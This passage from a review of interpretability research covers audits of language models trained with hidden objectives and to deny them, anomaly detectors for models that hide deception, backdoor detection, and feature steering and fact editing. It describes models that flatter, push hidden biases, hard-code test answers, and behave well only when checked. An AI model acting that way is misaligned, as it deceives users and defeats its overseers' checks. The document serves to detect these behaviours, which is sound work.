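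Denamganaï suggests a cleaner test, in which researchers would leave a transcript unchanged and push the model's activations towards one of two personas. Anyone who reads only the text would identify the persona correctly half the time, so a verbaliser could do better only by using the activations. The researchers would still need independent evidence that the push had produced the intended internal state.

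### Audits with a known answer

Detectors test for things that researchers have already thought to look for. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret and challenge others to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. Denamganaï reports that interpretability helped, but that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative.

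People can play such a game only once, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from examples of it and half from documents describing it. All had extra training not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional set of tools before making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

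| Tools | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that examine its internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of document-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

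An audit succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. An investigator could make nine false accusations without penalty, so the benchmark measures whether a tool helps find the truth but not whether it prevents false alarms. Even with this lenient scoring, honesty steering did badly, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted effort on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why the investigator often failed to benefit from useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder tool pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it found a model's bias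 against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one is hard.

The case for judging auditing tools only by how well they distinguish examples is weaker because someone can test a contrast, such as "trademark" versus "copyright", only after thinking of both. A natural language autoencoder is trained to produce explanations that help predict the activation vector, so its explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations could mention Russian before anyone had asked about it.

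### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Failed predictions can also help auditors. If they know what a model's activations normally look like, a vector that departs from this deserves attention even if nobody can interpret it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a general version of this idea. For example, a model might predict what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to replace it with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag the second case by comparing the reason for the prediction with the normal one.

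The method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, because the two don't always occur together. In one of the centre's examples, a model writes a story in which a character gives a wrong answer. The model may have written it because it hasn't learned the right answer, or because it predicts that the character would lie. The centre also hopes the method would catch a model that answers honestly during training only to protect itself and starts lying after release.

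Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions only. One of the simplest measures how far a new activation vector x lies from the normal ones:

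d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the normal vectors and Σ describes how they vary, so a departure from μ counts for more in directions where the normal vectors vary little. The table shows AUCs for telling Bob questions from Alice questions, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
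| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but on several other tasks most did no better than chance. In some of these cases, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. But the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the difference. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls such results discouraging, because a model could develop important abnormal behaviour without setting off these detectors.

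Anomaly detectors also have a near-miss problem. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues used 32 names instead, and the detectors did worse on most tasks, apparently because some of their earlier success had come from detecting unusual inputs rather than unusual reasons for the model's output.

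Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't look at activations at all. They change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and after each change they measure the model's error on a set of trusted examples and on the output under suspicion. If the same machinery produces both, the same changes should harm both, so the errors should rise and fall together:

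score = average over trusted examples z of corr(error on z, error on the suspect output)

A low score suggests that a different mechanism produced the output. This was tested on language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The AUC was at least 0.98 for every kind of backdoor tested, even in models trained to disguise their activations.

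A lie may be harder to catch than a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues argue that a planted mechanism must sit mostly in parts of the weights that normal behaviour doesn't depend on, or it would disrupt that behaviour. But a deceptive model might use the same knowledge to lie as it uses to tell the truth. The Alignment Research Center accepts that both could involve the same parts of the model, and only hopes that the mechanisms will still differ. The method also needs trusted examples. If a model behaves well on those only because it predicts that someone will check, that calculated behaviour will count as normal.

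Even a very good anomaly detector can't establish that a model is lying. Rare languages, new jokes and crime novels may all produce unusual processing, and they are probably far more common than deception. The auditor still has to work out what the anomaly might be and test the deceptive explanation against the innocent ones, which again requires contrasts.

Auditors could also use written explanations to find anomalies, by looking for texts on which a feature is strongly active although its explanation predicts no activity. The explanation would give them a place to start. But when Paulo and Belrose tried to rewrite a layer, the simulator wrongly predicted activity for about one in five inactive features. With explanations that poor, nearly every mismatch would come from a bad explanation rather than from something unusual in the network.

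## Which standard serves editing a model's behaviour

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop flattering its users and finds a feature with the explanation "praise for someone's work". The explanation could describe exactly when the feature is active without showing what lowering it would do. If the feature helps the model write praise, lowering it should reduce the flattery. But if it only helps the model recognise praise in what it reads, lowering it could leave the flattery unchanged and stop the model from recognising when a user compliments someone.

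Anyone who edits a model has to choose a unit, predict the main effect of raising, lowering or removing it, and predict the side effects. An explanation based on activations can help with one of these tasks but be nearly useless for another.

### Turning up "primary"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". They steered the model by increasing the feature's activation while the model was writing. At a medium strength, the model's continuation of "She saw a" mentioned a teacher, which they counted as no effect. At a high strength, it wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A unit that is active on one word often matters for predicting the next word.

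Another feature, in a later layer, made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. The words that activate this feature most strongly include none of the hair-related words it promotes.

To measure both roles, Arad and colleagues first listed the 20 tokens that each feature should promote most. They got this list by multiplying the feature's vector by the table of weights that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they raised the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured the change in

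P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the rank of the best-placed token from the list among the model's predictions, p is that token's probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. They scored 6,800 features from two models. High input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both.

A low input score means only that the feature activates on different tokens from those it promotes; its inputs may still be easy to describe. The hair feature, for example, could have an input score of zero even if descriptions of people's appearance explained its activations very well. The result is a reason not to assume that a feature promotes whatever activates it.

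### Scoring an explanation by its effects

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes some property of the model's output that people can easily describe. Their intervention score measures how well an explanation z describes the effect of altering a feature:

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

Here g is text the model writes normally from a prompt, and i is text it writes from the same prompt with the feature altered. A scorer model reads each text and gives the explanation a probability, p, and E is the average over prompts and texts. If the probability of the explanation "numbers" is 0.5% after the normal text and 2% after the altered text, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4.

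A strong enough push would make almost any feature easy to explain, because the model would write the same word whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as

σ = E[D(p(· | x), p′(· | x))]

where p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities on prompt x before and after the change, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. They adjusted the push on each feature until σ was close to a chosen value, usually within 10%.

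The explainer model also used effects to write the explanations. It saw ten prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the feature was active, and the tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was raised. The scorer then judged continuations of up to eight tokens from each of 30 other prompts. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the explanations scored higher than when they were shuffled among the features.

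One feature in that layer makes the model write words related to reputation. Its ordinary explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, not far above guessing. The feature is active wherever the next words are likely to concern reputation, so an explainer would have to reproduce much of the model's reasoning about what comes next to describe all those places, but could describe the effect in one word. Paulo and colleagues expect this advantage to matter more as models become more capable, because input patterns will get harder to describe while some of the effects stay simple.

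They also found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and scores on fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The fuzzing scores are for explanations written from activating texts, while the intervention scores are for explanations written from the features' effects. The correlation therefore means that features whose inputs are easy to describe tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. It doesn't show how well an explanation of a feature's inputs would predict its effects, so it isn't evidence that better explanations are worse guides to editing.

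### Descriptions drawn from outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions written from the texts that most strongly activate a unit with descriptions written from the unit's effects on the model's output. They did this for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models.

They found the effects with two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. VocabProj is the multiplication that Arad and colleagues used to list promoted tokens, and it needs no texts or intervention. TokenChange raises the unit's activation on 32 short excerpts and records which tokens' scores change most. An explainer model then turns either list into a description.

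The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers increased the unit's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

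On one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Someone editing a model can therefore learn something about a feature's effect from what activates it, but less than from VocabProj, which takes a single multiplication. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence did best on both tests. Adding the promoted tokens to the activating texts raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%, so knowing what a feature does also helps predict when it will be active.

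The experiment included the explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected from 25 candidates by simulation score. These had the highest pass rate on the input test, 90%, compared with 86% for ordinary descriptions from activating texts. They still did worse on the output test than descriptions based on effects, so selecting explanations for how well they predict activations hadn't made up for the missing information about effects.

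Input and output descriptions can complement each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active in sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but either one alone would mislead someone editing the model. The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23% of cases the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one.

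The output test has a familiar weakness because its wrong answers come from random units. "War" could pass even if the feature promoted only sporting contests. The researchers also call the test fairly noisy, and they didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, which anyone editing the model's behaviour needs to do.

### Do better explanations lead to better edits?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and gave each an average explanation score, using a form of detection. They also measured how well the features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that if two autoencoders are picked at random, the one with the higher explanation score is also better for steering about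 65% of the time. The relation was strongest for the autoencoders with the fewest active features.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much raising each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This criterion measures the size of a feature's effect without using its explanation, yet it at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. They conclude that explanation scores are at best irrelevant among the most effective features, but the correlation they cite, −0.07, is between explanation scores and the *percentage gain* from selection. If the autoencoders with better explanations had higher steering scores before selection and all of them gained by similar percentages, they would still have higher scores afterwards. The study also compares averages over whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether a better explanation of a particular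 feature leads to a better edit.

The steering scores come from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows Arad and colleagues' results for concepts from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning applied to the model's internal states, and LoRA is a form applied to its weights.

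| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple methods outperform features. Arad and colleagues reply that most of the gap comes from choosing the wrong features. Their filter nearly doubles the score at layer 20, but at layer 31 the rerun accounts for most of the improvement. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused this. The filter also works by dropping concepts whose features have little effect. That is fine for someone who wants to show that features can steer a model, but it may leave a developer who needs a particular concept without a feature.

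The best evidence for choosing units by their activations comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. A feature counted as predicting a tag for a post if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored each match with a version of F1 that assumes every tag applies to one post in 1,000. If a tag actually applies to one in 100, each post that activates the feature but lacks the tag counts about ten times as much as it would in ordinary F1. A tag therefore scores well only if nearly every post that activates the feature has that tag.

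Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matching features and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. In several forums, the features did about as well as the published LoRA result but worse than prompting. The full procedure also filtered features by their output scores, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference. This surprised them, because a feature that correlates with a topic can't necessarily make the model write about it.

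Several things probably make this result look better than it is. The LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts, and plain tags are easier to steer towards than long automatic descriptions, as the improved prompting scores also suggest. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature and tuned parts of the matching procedure on steering results, although they held out one layer and several forums. But the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automatic descriptions, so the labels don't explain all of the improvement.

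Steering towards a topic is also easier than changing an ability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small test with the three features of Gemma 3 12B that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning. Raising them never improved accuracy on either of two sets of hard questions. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one feature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would get 25%, so the change had probably damaged the model's ability to give an answer at all. The paper warns that steering results are not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

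### Finding candidates cheaply

A defender of activation-based explanations can accept all this and reply that the explanations were only meant to narrow the search. An autoencoder has too many features for anyone to carefully test how each one affects every behaviour of interest. Researchers can instead record activations for all the features at once, search the explanations for a relevant phrase and test the few features that match.

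Jørgensen and Hansen's results support this reply, but saving compute is a weak argument for it. VocabProj takes one multiplication per feature, and the output score takes one run of the model on a short prompt. Both need less compute than collecting activating texts and having a language model explain them. Arad and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.01 to the output score, which removed about 60% of the features they sampled and raised the average success of steering. Their measure of success counted tokens from the same lists as the output score, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks, but AxBench's results point the same way.

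The case for using activations is stronger when no list of words would identify the behaviour. "Baseball" is easy to find among the tokens a feature promotes, but flattery can use almost any words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may work poorly for anything the model's vocabulary doesn't naturally express. A developer who has examples of flattering and honest answers can still look for features that are active on one group and not the other. Honest but warm answers would be the most useful comparison, for the same reasons as in auditing.

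Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had seemed never to be active and used the features' effects to write texts that might activate them. This worked for 62% of one kind of feature and 9% of another. An editor who relied only on recorded activations would have had no explanation for any of these features.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

Researchers had already run into a similar problem when they tried to rewrite single facts. ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in a city other than Seattle. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing, which locates facts by intervening on the model.

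Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this was a good way to choose. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each one, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then copied in internal states from an undisturbed run, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability recovered:

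tracing effect = p(true answer | noise, restored state) − p(true answer | noise)

The tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed, although edits should have worked best at layers with large effects if those layers held the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at layer 6 even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere.

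Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. When the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise used in tracing, tracing effects did predict success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing effects to choose the layer.

This is awkward for the causal standard, because tracing is itself an intervention. Tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore an answer, but an editor needs weights that can override one. A causal test is therefore useful to an editor only to the extent that it resembles the planned edit. For example, an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of switching a feature off may poorly predict the effect of tripling its activation.

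Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined earlier work that had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, and had made the model more truthful by editing them. The original kind of edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked about as well as retraining the whole model to be truthful, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

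When a program has searched for an edit that works, the edit's success is weak evidence about the edited part, as with the planted pathways that Liu and Chen studied. But the result is good news for a developer who only wants a more truthful model, because an edit can work without anyone knowing where the model represents truth.

### Predicting what else will change

Activation-based explanations are most useful for predicting the side effects of *removing* a feature. If a feature's activation is zero throughout a text, setting it to zero changes nothing, so side effects can occur only in texts where the feature was active. An editor with a complete account of those texts knows where to look. Recall matters more than precision here. For example, an editor who trusted the "days of the week" explanation from the audit of OpenAI's neurons wouldn't have thought to check texts about Philadelphia.

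The predictive standard also helps with editing, because removing a feature changes the model's state most where the feature was most active. But an editor can't tell from the strength of the activation alone what effect that change will have.

Raising a feature offers no such protection. In most steering experiments, researchers raise it at every token, including those where it would normally be inactive, and the explanation doesn't cover what will happen there. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production. Their benchmark measures some of that damage by rating fluency and instruction following, but a fluent answer can still contain a new factual error.

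Measuring side effects properly requires cases that the edit should leave alone. Hase and colleagues used such a measure, the neighbourhood score. After an edit that moves Paris to another country, for example, they would check whether Marseille had moved too:

score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the new, false answer for the neighbouring subject before and after the edit. The score is 1 if the probability stayed the same and 0 if it changed as much as it could. If the probability for Marseille rose from 0.02 to 0.27, the score would be about 0.74.

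Neither the intervention score nor the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues includes near misses on the output side, such as Marseille. Both measure whether an explanation matches what changed, but not whether other things stayed the same. Holding σ constant limits the total disturbance but doesn't show what it consists of. The developer who lowers the "praise" feature should check whether the model still tells users their work is good when it is.
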